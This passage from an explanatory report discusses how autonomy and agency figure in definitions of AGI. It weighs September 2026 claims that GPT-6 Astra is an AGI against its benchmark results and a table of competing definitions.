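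To show that the level is a choice, they describe an agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same while the user's role changes. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. If she is the operator, she plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. If she is a collaborator, she and the agent share the work, and she can take over any part of it. If she is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research itself, occasionally asking her which questions matter most.

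Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it calculates all day without supervision. An agent that can browse the web and write and run code has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps asking for its user's opinion.

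The example shows that a capable system does not have to work alone. A surgeon does not become less intelligent when her hospital requires a colleague to approve each operation. But autonomy does depend on ability when the task is difficult. Developers can always remove the user from a simple task, but an agent that does a difficult one without her must be able to notice its own mistakes and recover from them. Morris and her co-authors allow for this when they say that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy. A system's current level of autonomy is therefore poor evidence of its intelligence, and the highest level at which it can work reliably is much better.

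### The claims of September 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society found that neither had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed, but noted that none of them is generally accepted.

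The results it collected show no clear split between answering questions and carrying out tasks. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, but 57.2 percent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests reasoning across many subjects. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests jobs done through typed commands. The tests differ in difficulty, so these percentages cannot show whether Astra is better at answering or at acting.

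The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. The same caution applies to Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which depended heavily on the scaffold.

The verdict on Astra depends largely on the role that agency plays in the definition.

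| Role of agency | Is Astra an AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None, as broad and skilled answers are enough | Yes | Chen and his co-authors had already accepted weaker models in February |
| Rated separately, as in Levels of AGI | Possibly | It would have to match skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, whatever its autonomy |
| Some of its parts count as abilities, such as planning and lasting memory | Doubtful | It can explore and plan, but its network keeps nothing from one request to the next |
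| High autonomy in most paid work, as in OpenAI's Charter | Not shown | Its highest scores are in mathematics and games, and even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees |
| Self-set goals | Not shown | The published tests all gave it a task or a game to play |
| A life with something at stake | No | It does not have to keep itself in existence |

Brockman's claim is therefore easier to defend by the standard in *Nature* than by the definition in his own company's Charter. If Astra worked for several months in a range of ordinary jobs, with no more supervision than a new employee gets, and did better than most people in them, that would be strong evidence that it met the Charter's definition. Bruiger would still see a tool without a life of its own. Chen and his co-authors do not require such evidence to call a system generally intelligent.
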